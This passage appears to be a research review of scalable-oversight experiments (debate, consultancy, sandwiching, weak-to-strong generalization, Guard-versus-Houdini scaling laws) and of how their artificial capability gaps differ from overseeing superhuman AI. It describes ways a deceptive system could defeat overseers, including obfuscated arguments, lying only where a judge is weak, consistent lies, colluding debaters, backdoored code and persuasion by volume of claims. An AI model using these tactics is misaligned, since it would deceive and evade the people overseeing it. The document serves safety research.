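The share of the gap closed is 0% if help makes no difference, and 100% if the judge does as well as someone with full expertise or the full text. It is negative if help makes the judge worse, as debate did for two of the judges in the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues.

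The table below applies the formula to three experiments. The accuracies come from the papers, but the shares in the last column do not.

| Experiment | Floor | With the protocol | Ceiling | Gap recovered (author's arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, MMLU with an assistant | 57.2% | 75.4% | 90% | 55% |
| Bowman and colleagues, timed QuALITY with an assistant | 48.6% | 76.8% | 93.5% | 63% |
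| Michael and colleagues, debate between people, human judges | 50% | 84% | 92.5% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues, debate between models, model judges | 48% | 75.6% | 92.5% | 62% |
| Khan and colleagues, debate between models, human judges | 60% | 88% | 89% or more | 97% or less |

Khan and colleagues also made this calculation themselves for model judges. On a set of 400 questions, debate recovered about 60% of the gap.

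### Why the shares don't form a ranking

The 97% for human judges is the least reliable figure in the table. It assumes a ceiling of 89%, which is the accuracy of untimed readers on all the HARD questions, but Khan and colleagues used only the questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly. They expected the true ceiling to be higher but did not measure it. The share of the gap closed would be 86% if the ceiling were 92.5%, and 70% if it were 100%.

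Their own data suggest that a ceiling of 89% is too low. When they pooled the answers of several judges, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. With a ceiling of 89%, that would close more than 120% of the gap, which would mean that people who had seen only quotations understood the stories better than people who had read them.

The ceiling for Michael and colleagues is also 92.5%, but this is a coincidence. Khan and colleagues measured theirs by giving the story to the model judge, while Michael and colleagues estimated theirs by asking debaters after each debate how correct the official answer was. The debaters called it totally ambiguous 10% of the time and leaned towards incorrect another 3%. Michael and colleagues treated the ambiguous cases as coin flips, but warned that the real ceiling might be higher, because a debater can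 sometimes guess which answer the question writer had in mind without agreeing with it.

Michael and colleagues also assumed their floor of 50% instead of measuring it. Their judges usually felt they were guessing, but the people in the other study may have felt the same, and they scored 60% on similar questions without help. With a floor of 60%, the share of the gap closed falls from 80% to 74%.

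The share of the gap closed in Bowman and colleagues' experiments depends on whether one counts individuals or votes. Using the votes of four people for both the floor and the assisted score lowers the share from 55% to 50% on MMLU but raises it from 63% to 83% on timed QuALITY. The 83% figure is arguably fairer, since the 93.5% ceiling for QuALITY also comes from a vote. The MMLU ceiling is a guess either way, and removing the strongest participant from each task lowered both floors.

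The questions and judges differ too. Bowman and colleagues drew a random sample of QuALITY questions with four options, whereas the debate experiments used filtered HARD questions with two. Khan and colleagues began with 30 human judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their answers best. Most of Michael and colleagues' judges belonged to a university debate team. A higher share might therefore reflect easier questions or better judges, and the table doesn't separate these from the protocol's effect.

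Comparisons within one experiment are more informative than comparisons across experiments, because the questions and judges stay the same. In the 400-question test by Khan and colleagues, debate's advantage over the other protocols grew as the judge models became more capable, while consultancy recovered a smaller share of the gap.

### Which baseline to subtract

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion even within one experiment. Khan and colleagues compared debate with both direct answering and consultancy:

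| Judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues | Direct answering | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's gain over direct answering | Debate's gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 28 points | 10 points |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 75.6% | 27.6 points | 21.6 points |

Debate improved on direct answering by about the same amount for people and models, but its advantage over consultancy was more than twice as large for models. People gained 18 points from a single unreliable consultant, which left less for an opponent to add. Model judges gained only 6 points from the consultant, and most of their improvement depended on having a second debater.

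A comparison with consultancy can show whether adding an opponent is worth the extra effort, but the result depends on how often the experimenters make the consultant lie. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were right about 60% of the time when a human consultant argued for the wrong answer. Assuming half the consultants were honest, the judges' overall accuracy of 74% implies that they were right about 88% of the time with an honest consultant. If only one consultant in ten had been dishonest, the same judges would have scored about 85%, slightly better than the 84% for debate. That estimate is rough, and judges would still miss 40% of the lies despite the higher average.

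A protocol can beat consultancy without beating no help. In the tests by Kenton and colleagues with no hidden text, debate reliably beat consultancy but did not reliably beat giving the judge no help.

The floor in sandwiching can also be the model's accuracy by itself, because a non-expert could copy its answers. With the model's best score as the floor, participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment closed 40% of the gap on MMLU and 37% on QuALITY.

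### The same measure in weak-to-strong generalization

Khan and colleagues took the formula from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, who call the result "performance gap recovered". Burns and colleagues trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included, and compared it with a copy trained on correct answers. The floor is the small model's accuracy, and the ceiling is that copy's accuracy.

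Recovering the whole gap in a debate experiment means that the judge does as well as someone who has read the text, whereas in weak-to-strong generalization it means that the stronger model lost nothing by learning from a weaker one. The weak supervisor doesn't get any better, and no debaters present arguments to it.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks after training on labels from a GPT-2-level model. A strong model trained this way may learn to copy its supervisor's mistakes, so Burns and colleagues also rewarded it for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. On the task most like RLHF, predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, ordinary training on weak labels usually recovered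 only about 10%.

Information that real overseers wouldn't have can also raise these shares. Strong students often became more accurate early in training and then got worse as they picked up the supervisor's errors. When the researchers used the correct answers to choose the best point to stop training, the share of the gap recovered on language tasks rose by 15 percentage points, but they didn't count this as a valid method.

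The share recovered at one capability gap may also be a poor predictor of the share recovered at another. When the supervisor stayed the same, larger students recovered a larger share of the gap on language tasks but a smaller share on chess puzzles.

### Putting the gap on a continuous scale

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treated the capability gap as a continuous variable and studied how the overseer's chance of success changes with it. They measured general ability by a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A lead of 400 points means people should prefer the stronger model about ten times as often as the weaker one.

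In each game, they call the overseer the Guard and the model trying to defeat oversight Houdini. They ran the games with different pairs of models and used the results to give every model two further ratings, one as Guard and one as Houdini. These ratings use the Elo formula that Khan and colleagues used for debaters, so a Guard rated 400 points below its Houdini should win about 9% of the time.

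They then related skill in a role to general ability. Their model has three stages. A model below some general rating g₁ is too weak to play properly, so small improvements don't help. Between g₁ and a higher rating g₂, skill rises in a straight line:

E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁)

where E₁ is the rating of a player too weak for the game and α is the number of points of skill that each point of general ability adds. Above g₂, further ability makes no difference.

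A simple counting game illustrates all three stages. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who can always leave the count at 1, 6, 11 or 16 is certain to win, so a model that has found this strategy cannot improve further. Engels and colleagues had models write programs to play the game, and the results broadly followed the predicted curve.

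For the four oversight games, a statistical criterion determined whether the flat stages were needed to fit the data. The last column of the table gives the estimated success rates when the final Houdini is 400 points more capable than the first Guard.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | How the Guard's skill changes with general ability | How Houdini's skill changes | Estimated success at 400 points |
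|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which of six players is secretly eliminating the others | Rises more steeply | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which debater has the right answer | Rises | Stays flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden fault in a program | Barely rises | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its developer | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

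A debate judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random play almost never succeeds in the other games. This makes debate's 51.7% success rate look far better than the others, but it is only about 3% of the way from a floor of 50% to a ceiling of 100%. The debate results in the main analysis also come from 20 questions, all from TruthfulQA. The judge's skill rose in a similar way on QuALITY and on logic puzzles, but it was mostly flat on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

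In Backdoor Code, Houdini has to change a program so that it still passes its normal tests but fails on one chosen input. Stronger models produced more working backdoors, but these were no harder to detect, so the steep rise in Houdini's skill doesn't show that stronger models are better at deceiving the Guard. Houdini's advantage might therefore stop growing once models can reliably write working backdoors, and extending the trend in a straight line would then make oversight look harder than it is. Alternatively, models beyond the tested range might learn to write subtler backdoors, which would make oversight harder.

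### Chains of overseers

The success rates in the table describe a chain of overseers. A trusted model oversees one slightly more capable than itself, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Shorter steps are easier, but the whole chain fails if any step does, so its success rate is the product of the rates for each step:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

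They calculated P for chains of up to 20 equal steps and reported the best result.

More steps help only if the game favours the Guard enough. Suppose both roles gain one point of skill for each point of general ability, and that Guard and Houdini are evenly matched when equally capable. A single 400-point step then succeeds about 9% of the time. Splitting it into two 200-point steps lowers this to 6%, because each step succeeds only 24% of the time and both must succeed. If the Guard instead has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps raise this to 58%, with each succeeding 76% of the time, but three steps lower it to about 56%.

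The estimates at 400 points go beyond the data, because the 14 models' Arena ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a spread of only 274 points. Engels and colleagues assumed that the fitted lines continue without levelling off, although their own theory predicts that the lines will eventually do so. Their finding that success generally declines further as the gap grows depends even more on this assumption. The Arena rating, their measure of general ability, reflects what people like in an answer as well as how capable the model is.

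The experiments tested only single steps, so the result for the whole chain was also a calculation. It assumes that success at one step does not depend on what happened at another, but in practice a mistake that one overseer misses could make the next overseer less reliable. It also assumes that a model is trustworthy once it has been overseen successfully, but the models in these games were only prompted to play a role.

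Burns and colleagues trained a chain of models in which each model labelled examples for a larger one. On chess puzzles, a chain with two intermediate models recovered more of the gap than training the largest model directly on the smallest one's labels. In preliminary tests, the same approach helped only slightly on language tasks and did not help with predicting people's preferences between chatbot replies.

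## What a superhuman system would have that the stand-ins lack

Engels and colleagues measured the capability gap in rating points, which treats a superhuman system as having more of the same abilities as current models. Such a system would probably also differ from the stand-ins in ways that no rating measures. Each of the seven differences below could cause a protocol that works in the laboratory to fail outside it, or occasionally cause one that fails in the laboratory to work outside it.

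### 1. Reasoning that the judge cannot follow

Once the judge in the debate about Pashkov had seen the lines about the invoice, the judge could interpret them about as well as the debaters could. A superhuman system might reason better than the judge, who could then fail to tell a sound argument from a flawed one even with every relevant fact. Debate relies on the opponent to point out the flaw, but *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that the opponent may be unable to find it.

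Researchers had people debate physics problems in front of judges who reasoned carefully but were weak at physics. Judges qualified by answering all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and getting at least one easy physics question wrong. The researchers found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal mistake that neither side knew how to locate, which they call an obfuscated argument. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument, so the judge finds the two cases hard to tell apart.

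Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody has found. The question is whether it has any. The honest debater says yes, and supports this with a standard test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could also factor the number. They didn't expect this trick to fool anyone, because the honest side can explain that testing a number is much easier than factoring it, whereas it had no comparable explanation for the arguments about physics.

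They also gave a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, then asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of the two is false. The debater can split each of them again in the same way, and after ten rounds the argument consists of 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. A judge who checks one claim at random will find the false one less than 0.1% of the time.

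The mathematical case for debate assumed that both sides play optimally, finding the flaw however much computing it takes. For debaters with realistic limits, Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust only answers in a class called MA, which is probably much smaller than PSPACE. MA resembles NP, except that the checker may make random choices and, rarely, a mistake. In practice, the whole argument has to be short enough to write out and check, which is a severe restriction. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of a computation that people can judge may be too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short. Human experts have a similar problem when they are rightly sure of an answer from long experience but can't explain why to a layperson.

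Experiments with a hidden text hardly test for obfuscated arguments, whose flaws even the opposing debater can't locate, because a few quotations can usually give the judge the relevant information the debaters have. Experiments with weaker models as judges come closer, because those judges do misjudge arguments they can read in full, but the debaters could usually say where the mistake was. It is also uncertain how often obfuscation would work. Barnes and Christiano showed that people can construct such arguments, but when a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, they replied that they had not tested this systematically.

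Theorists have since proposed prover-estimator debate, in which one player breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, partly so that players gain nothing by obfuscating. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play it. They report that the incentives failed even though they had matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### 2. Superhuman persuasion

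The debaters who faced human judges were mostly students or language models from 2023 and 2024, and GPT-4 lied poorly in Michael and colleagues' experiment. Newer models argue much better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people and models tried to change participants' views on ten British policy questions by text chat. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000, but the models still moved opinions 6.0 points further than they did on a 100-point scale. After 43 of the debaters spent eight hours practising with the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, its lead was 4.1 points.

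The models' lead disappeared when they had to write at human length and speed. Normally they produced 294 words in less than a second, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. The number of claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated with participants' feeling that the partner had made things up (r = 0.05).

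These conversations resemble consultancy because they have one persuader and no opponent, and they are a good reason not to rely on consultancy. The AI's lead was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among the better informed), so the risk may grow with the capability gap. Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues asked again five to ten months later, but that is too late to help a judge who must give a verdict the same day. However, the participants were giving opinions and had not been asked to work out which claims were true.

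The implications for debate are less clear. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. But if persuasiveness comes largely from the number of claims, a liar can make them as easily as an honest debater, and perhaps faster than an opponent can refute them. The result could then reverse when debaters have no story to quote from.

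Most debate experiments limit the length of speeches, and a similar restriction removed an AI's lead over people. Real overseers could impose the same limits, so the limits aren't necessarily unrealistic. They would help less against a system that was more persuasive per word.

### 3. Lies the system chooses to tell

In most debate and consultancy experiments, researchers choose the lie and ask a model trained to be honest to defend it. A system with its own reasons to deceive could choose when to lie. Suppose a judge catches 90% of lies on nine topics but only 10% on a tenth. If researchers spread the lies evenly across the topics, the judge catches 82% of them. A system that knows the judge's weak topic and lies only about that will go uncaught 90% of the time, and its honesty on the other topics will make the judge more inclined to trust it.

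In 2024, Kenton and colleagues let the model choose its own answer in open consultancy. This is only a partial remedy, because the wrong answers in that experiment were mistakes that the model had no incentive to hide.

Deliberate lies would also deprive people of one of their best ways to spot an error, which is to notice inconsistencies in a model's answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people question GPT-3.5 about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, with two possible answers to each question. In 72 conversations, the participant reached the right answer although the model had given the wrong one when asked directly beforehand. In 20 of these, the model changed its answer and supported the right one. In 40 others, participants got it to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies to different questions. A competent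 liar would keep its answers consistent, as Recchia and colleagues pointed out, and so would a model that was sincerely and consistently mistaken.

Consistent lying is a particular problem for sandwiching experiments, where people have mostly worked with a single assistant and looked for inconsistencies. In debate, an opponent can expose a consistent lie if it tries to, but two copies of a deceptive system might both let the judge stay misled. The reward for winning is supposed to prevent this, but researchers can't test whether it does with debaters that simply follow instructions to disagree.

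### 4. Strategies that only training would find

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, but most of the experiments are inference-only, meaning researchers prompt models to play a role without training them on the judge's verdicts. Picking the most convincing of several drafts is a poor imitation of training because it can only find things the model was already reasonably likely to write. If the model would use a certain trick once in a million attempts, the chance of seeing it among 32 drafts is about 1 in 31,000. Reinforcement learning can make the trick routine by rewarding each small step towards it.

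In the experiments that did train against a weak judge, both proposers and critics learned to fool it, which suggests that this training matters a great deal. An inference-only result can therefore be too optimistic about how reliable a judge will remain. It can also be too pessimistic, because training teaches debaters to find better evidence and, with a critic, made proposers more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues expected more capable debaters to lead to better judgements as long as their ability to refute arguments kept pace with their ability to make them, but refutation added little in their own experiment.

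These training runs all used models as judges, so we still don't know which human weaknesses a debater would discover over thousands of rounds. The strategies that work on people would probably differ from those that work on a small language model. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that making many claims could be one that works on people.

### 5. Judges who already believe something

Michael and colleagues' judges usually began a debate with no idea which answer was right, because they had never heard of the story being debated. People who oversee AI systems will have opinions about both the subject and the system. If they know the system is usually right, they may accept its mistakes too.

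Recchia and colleagues studied this second kind of belief. They told participants that the AI was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and chose the questions so that it was right on exactly 75% of them. Participants started at 55% accuracy and reached 71% after questioning the model, which was less than the 75% they would have reached by copying its answers (p = 0.007). Some participants had first read the model's arguments for both options, which made them more accurate on the questions it got wrong but not significantly more accurate overall.

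In a second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes per question to check GPT-4's answer online. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. Participants were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without, again no better than the 75% they would have got by always agreeing with GPT-4. Checking online made them more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong.

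These results are less encouraging than those of Bowman and colleagues, whose participants did better with a model's help than they or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that experiment and found that, on MMLU, participants were less likely to be right when a conversation went beyond one turn. They suggested that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the longer conversations may simply have been about harder questions. But the explanation fits a task on which people and the model were about equally good.

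That strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together usually beat either one alone when the people were better at the task, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. If this pattern holds, Bowman and colleagues' result would reverse once the AI is better at the task than the person, which is when oversight becomes necessary.

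In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) looked at judges' existing beliefs about the subject. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge specific factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite scientific sources in both roles.

| Accuracy in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues | Before consultancy | After consultancy | Before debate | After debate |
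|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 63.4% | 55.9% | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| All judges | 61.4% | 60.0% | 63.2% | 70.1% |

Both groups became more accurate after debates. But for sceptics, the advantage over consultancy was only 4.7 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.2), and more than half of it existed before the arguments began. The experiment is also a weaker test of stubborn beliefs than it appears. The two groups began with nearly the same accuracy, so their general views can't have had much influence on how they judged these particular claims.

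Judges' deference did more harm than their stubbornness. When mainstream judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 39.5% kept it, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. Having an opponent argue the other side seems to help, since mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates but 22.9% of consultancies. Judges would presumably defer even more to a system they knew to be superhuman. Experiments that use unfamiliar fiction and hide which answer the system prefers don't capture this effect.

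### 6. Mistakes that judge and debater share

When a weaker model judges a stronger one, the two have often learned from similar data and may have the same misconceptions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models resemble each other in this respect. Two very accurate models will often agree just because both are right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

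CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

CAPA stands for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. A score of 0 means two models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means they always agree. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time should give the same answer to about 81% of questions with four options. If two models with that accuracy agree on 90%, their CAPA is about 0.46.

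Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, 51% to 41%.

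A judge from another developer only partly solves the problem, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

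The overlap also seems to be growing. In a comparison of over 100 open models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models resembled other developers' models more closely. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar errors.

How much shared mistakes affect an oversight experiment depends on the protocol. If researchers assign opposing answers, one debater always argues for the truth and so at least challenges a shared misconception. If a model chooses its answer and a copy criticises it, the critic may miss the proposer's mistake, and a judge from the same developer may miss it too. People's mistakes probably overlap less with a model's, in which case these experiments make oversight look harder than it would be with human judges. But a judge similar to the model may also find its correct reasoning easier to follow, an advantage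 that a person judging a superhuman system would not have.

### 7. No answer key

Experimenters use the right answers to score the final result, but also to choose between prompts, set the number of rounds and decide when a judge is good enough. Someone overseeing a superhuman system would have to make these choices without knowing which of them led to correct answers.

The danger is greatest in training, where the reward can keep rising while accuracy falls, as Kenton and colleagues found without a critic. Barnes and Christiano expected more generally that if nobody knows the right answer, almost any system of incentives will tend to reward what sounds plausible to the supervisors.

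Without an answer key, the other disanalogies also become harder to detect. A judge that shares the debater's misconceptions will agree with it, and that agreement will look like success. Recchia and colleagues could not have discovered without a key that their participants would have done better by copying the model.

Developers can still spot signs of some failures, such as a critic winning nearly every debate or the judge's explanations shrinking to a fraction of their former length. They can also adjust a protocol on questions with known answers and then use it on questions without them. This assumes that the same settings work best for both, which is doubtful because Elasky and colleagues found that rewording the judge's instructions can halve the benefit of debate on a single task.

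### The case for imperfect stand-ins

Researchers still have good reasons to run these experiments even if all seven points are right. A protocol that can't help someone who merely hasn't read a short story is unlikely to help people supervise a superhuman system, so researchers can use an easy test to reject bad protocols with little effort. Because the experimenters know the answers, they can also see when a protocol misleads the judge and often find out why.

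Barnes and Christiano's debate experiments show how useful human stand-ins can be. Their dishonest debaters at first avoided losing by being evasive, so the researchers made both sides state explicit claims and continued the debate on one of those claims. The dishonest debaters also used vague words and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The researchers therefore added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent saved when the opponent made a statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since, so it can't adapt its answer. Obfuscated arguments remained a problem after these changes. Human debaters were able to find this problem, and a more capable debater could presumably exploit it too.

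But failing an easy test predicts failure on a hard one only if the hard test has all the difficulties of the easy one, and often it doesn't. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps only when the judge is above a certain level of ability, so failure with a very weak model as judge doesn't imply failure with a human judge. Debaters can also be too weak or badly trained, which may be why training them on QuALITY brought no clear benefit until Arnesen and colleagues tried it.

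Some stand-ins are harder than the real situation in other ways. Barnes and Christiano first hired judges through an online platform and got poor verdicts, partly because the judges weren't paying attention. They also couldn't save copies of human debaters for cross-examination, so they had to let debaters revise earlier statements or bring in a teammate who had seen only the first part of the debate. With AI debaters, saving a copy is easy. Real overseers could also take weeks over an important decision, consult specialists and read any document they liked.

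Success on an easy test is weaker evidence than failure, because any of the seven disanalogies might keep the result from carrying over to a superhuman system. Success still shows that the protocol can work under some conditions, and researchers can then remove those conditions one at a time to see which ones it needs.

Researchers can also respond to a failure by removing the handicaps that might explain it. Recchia and colleagues worried that participants in their first study had been held back by having only about seven minutes per question and no outside sources. For the second study, they hired people who had already proved reliable, paid them at least $840 each and let them search the web. These participants were still no more accurate than the model, which makes it harder to blame the first failure on the experimental conditions.

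## What the papers say about the limits of their own gap

Every artificial gap differs from the real one, and a warning about this is more useful if readers can tell from it in which direction to correct the result. Suppose a team tests whether laypeople can supervise a medical assistant by asking it about warfarin and ibuprofen. The team could write that future systems will be more capable, so the results might not carry over, but that is true of every such experiment. It would help more to write that the assistant often contradicted itself when it was wrong, that a competent liar would not, and that the laypeople's measured accuracy is therefore probably too high. Better still, the team could repeat the experiment with an assistant that doesn't contradict itself.

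For each of six papers, the table shows where the researchers present their capability gap as a stand-in, which differences from real oversight they name, and whether they go beyond a plain disclaimer.

| Paper | Where they present the gap as a stand-in | Differences they name | How the differences could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | Introduction and discussion | Artificial time limit; arguments that don't answer each other | Tried three time limits; suggested adding counter-arguments |
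| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | No limitations section; a remark in the conclusion | Reading comprehension may differ from technical tasks | Debate might still help elsewhere |
| Bowman and colleagues | Abstract, introduction, methods, list of limitations | Fixed model; answer key in place of experts; answers revealed; participants removed; familiar type of question | Give a direction for some, such as the removed participants |
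| Michael and colleagues | Methods, list of limitations | Short fiction; judges without opinions; a gap only in access to a text; possibly weak liars | Accuracy may be too high if the liars missed better strategies |
| Khan and colleagues | Abstract, introduction, discussion | A gap only in information; debaters trained to be honest; verified quotations; short texts | Without verified evidence, a liar could invent the story |
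| Burns and colleagues | Abstract, methods, a separate section on disanalogies | Students that find their supervisor hard to imitate; tasks that resemble the training data | Both probably make the results too good; partly tested |

### Which way the result is wrong

Burns and colleagues, who trained strong models on the labels of weak ones, give the fullest account of these limits. They say their design removes a major disanalogy in earlier work, where people supervised models that did not yet pose the problems expected of superhuman systems. They then discuss two that remain.

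"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" calls one limit of its setup "imitation saliency". A future model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. If people then label its training examples, the easiest way for it to match the labels may be to predict what a person would answer, mistakes included, even when it knows better. In the experiment, small language models supplied the labels, and the strong models had no comparable practice at predicting what a small model would answer. The strong models were therefore less likely to copy their labelers' mistakes, and the paper warns that this may inflate its results.

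The researchers also counted how often students repeated their supervisors' errors. Larger students did so less than smaller ones, although the training rewarded copying and the larger students had more capacity for it. This makes the worry more serious, because some of the large students' success may come from being bad at imitating small models. In experiments described in an appendix, the researchers gave students artificial supervisors that made different kinds of errors. Students did better when the errors were hard to imitate, though the extra reward for confident predictions could help even when the errors were easy to imitate.

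The other disanalogy is "pretraining leakage". The strong models were pretrained on human text that very likely included questions much like the test questions. One task, for example, consists of simple science questions, which people often discuss online. The weak labels may therefore only have had to draw out abilities the student had already learned from human examples. People can't write examples of superhuman performance, so a model would have to acquire superhuman abilities some other way, and those might be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues say that this, too, could make their results overly optimistic.

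"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" used images to test whether weak supervision works when the student hasn't already seen the task done in its training data, a problem called leakage. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and the student was a newer model that had learned from pictures without labels. The student did much better than AlexNet, so weak supervision can work without leakage. The test doesn't show how much leakage raised the scores on language tasks. Measuring that would require a language model that had read nothing relevant to those tasks.

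They raise leakage again when discussing one particular result. Their worst results were on predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, and they improved these by first training the student on the replies alone, without the preferences. Some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, so the student could have learned from them what a good reply looks like. The researchers suggest repeating the test with replies from weaker models only.

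Because both disanalogies make the experiment too easy, they make it less certain that weak supervision can draw out much of what a strong model knows, which is one of the paper's two main conclusions. They strengthen the other, that RLHF in its present form will probably work poorly on superhuman models, because a method that leaves a large shortfall on the easy version of a problem is unlikely to do better on the hard version. Readers can work this out only because the researchers said in which direction the disanalogies bias the results. These inferences could change if someone finds a disanalogy that makes the experiment too hard, and the researchers ask others to look for more disanalogies. They also suggest having third-graders supervise today's best models, to see whether the results resemble those with weak models as supervisors.

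Michael and colleagues list five limitations. The one most directly about the gap is that they address only "a limited notion of expertise gap", in which the debaters have a text that the judge lacks. They say it isn't clear how the result would generalize to larger gaps in knowledge or to differences in reasoning and persuasion. In 2023 there was little evidence to support a more definite statement. A year later, Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped little or not at all when nothing was hidden from the judge, which suggests that the 2023 result is too optimistic a guide to gaps in ability.

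Judges were right in 84% of debates between people, but the researchers warn that this may be partly due to mistakes by the students who argued dishonestly. Those students might have missed strong ways to lie or given up too easily. Reading the transcripts can't settle this, because someone would have to invent a better lie, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater could have answered it. The researchers therefore want to train AI debaters hard enough to find such lies if they exist. They warn against using only models trained to be honest, because these might not find the best lies. Much more capable systems could then be the first to find them, and honest debaters would have no practice in answering them.

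The researchers also note that debate may fail when both sides' best arguments are too complex for the judge. They hope that a confused judge will at least remain unsure, so that the failure is harmless. Their data make this doubtful. When judges of human debates were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time, and the researchers acknowledge that confident judges were often too confident.

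The six limitations that Bowman and colleagues list could bias their result in different directions. Removing the two strongest participants made it harder to see cases where the assistant fails to help, so the benefit may look too large. Multiple-choice questions are also common on the web, so the assistant had to some extent been trained on material like the test. A year later, Burns and colleagues called much the same problem pretraining leakage. But participants could obtain only what the assistant would say when asked. Better incentives, or methods that examine what happens inside a model, might extract more, in which case the experiment understates what supervisors could achieve. Bowman and colleagues don't estimate the size of any of these effects, so the net direction is unknown.

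The paper includes a complete conversation to illustrate another limitation, that participants sometimes believed false claims. The question was which style of leadership produced the most work in a 1939 psychology experiment. The participant asked the assistant whether separate statements were true or false and reset the conversation between them, a strategy that several participants recommended. The assistant wrongly denied that authoritarian leadership had produced the most work, and the participant chose democratic leadership.

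The assistant contradicted itself. In one reply it called the democratic group the most productive, and in another it ranked a "participative" style above both the democratic and authoritarian ones. The participant either missed this or took "participative" and "democratic" to mean the same thing. The example is more useful than the general warning given with it, because it shows that someone can check an assistant's answers sensibly and still miss an inconsistency.

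### The same departure in five papers

How prominently researchers mention a limit also depends on what they think it threatens. Most of these experiments used an answer key to help the participants as well as to score them, but real overseers of a superhuman system will not have one.

Bowman and colleagues revealed the correct answer after every question. They list this among their limitations and planned to let future participants practise on a different task instead. Michael and colleagues also told judges the right answer after every debate. They explain in a footnote that they wanted judges to improve quickly, so that a small experiment would show as nearly as possible how debate works between skilled players, and they note that a real system might not have such feedback. Parrish and colleagues told workers in the one-round study whether they had been right, and say this was to help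 them improve and keep them interested.

Khan and colleagues avoided the problem by giving their human judges no feedback after an initial training phase and by deciding which judges to keep without using the right answers.

Burns and colleagues admit in a footnote that they checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development. To limit overfitting to those answers, they held back their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks until the end. If their methods had worked only because of overfitting, performance should have dropped on the model and tasks they held back.

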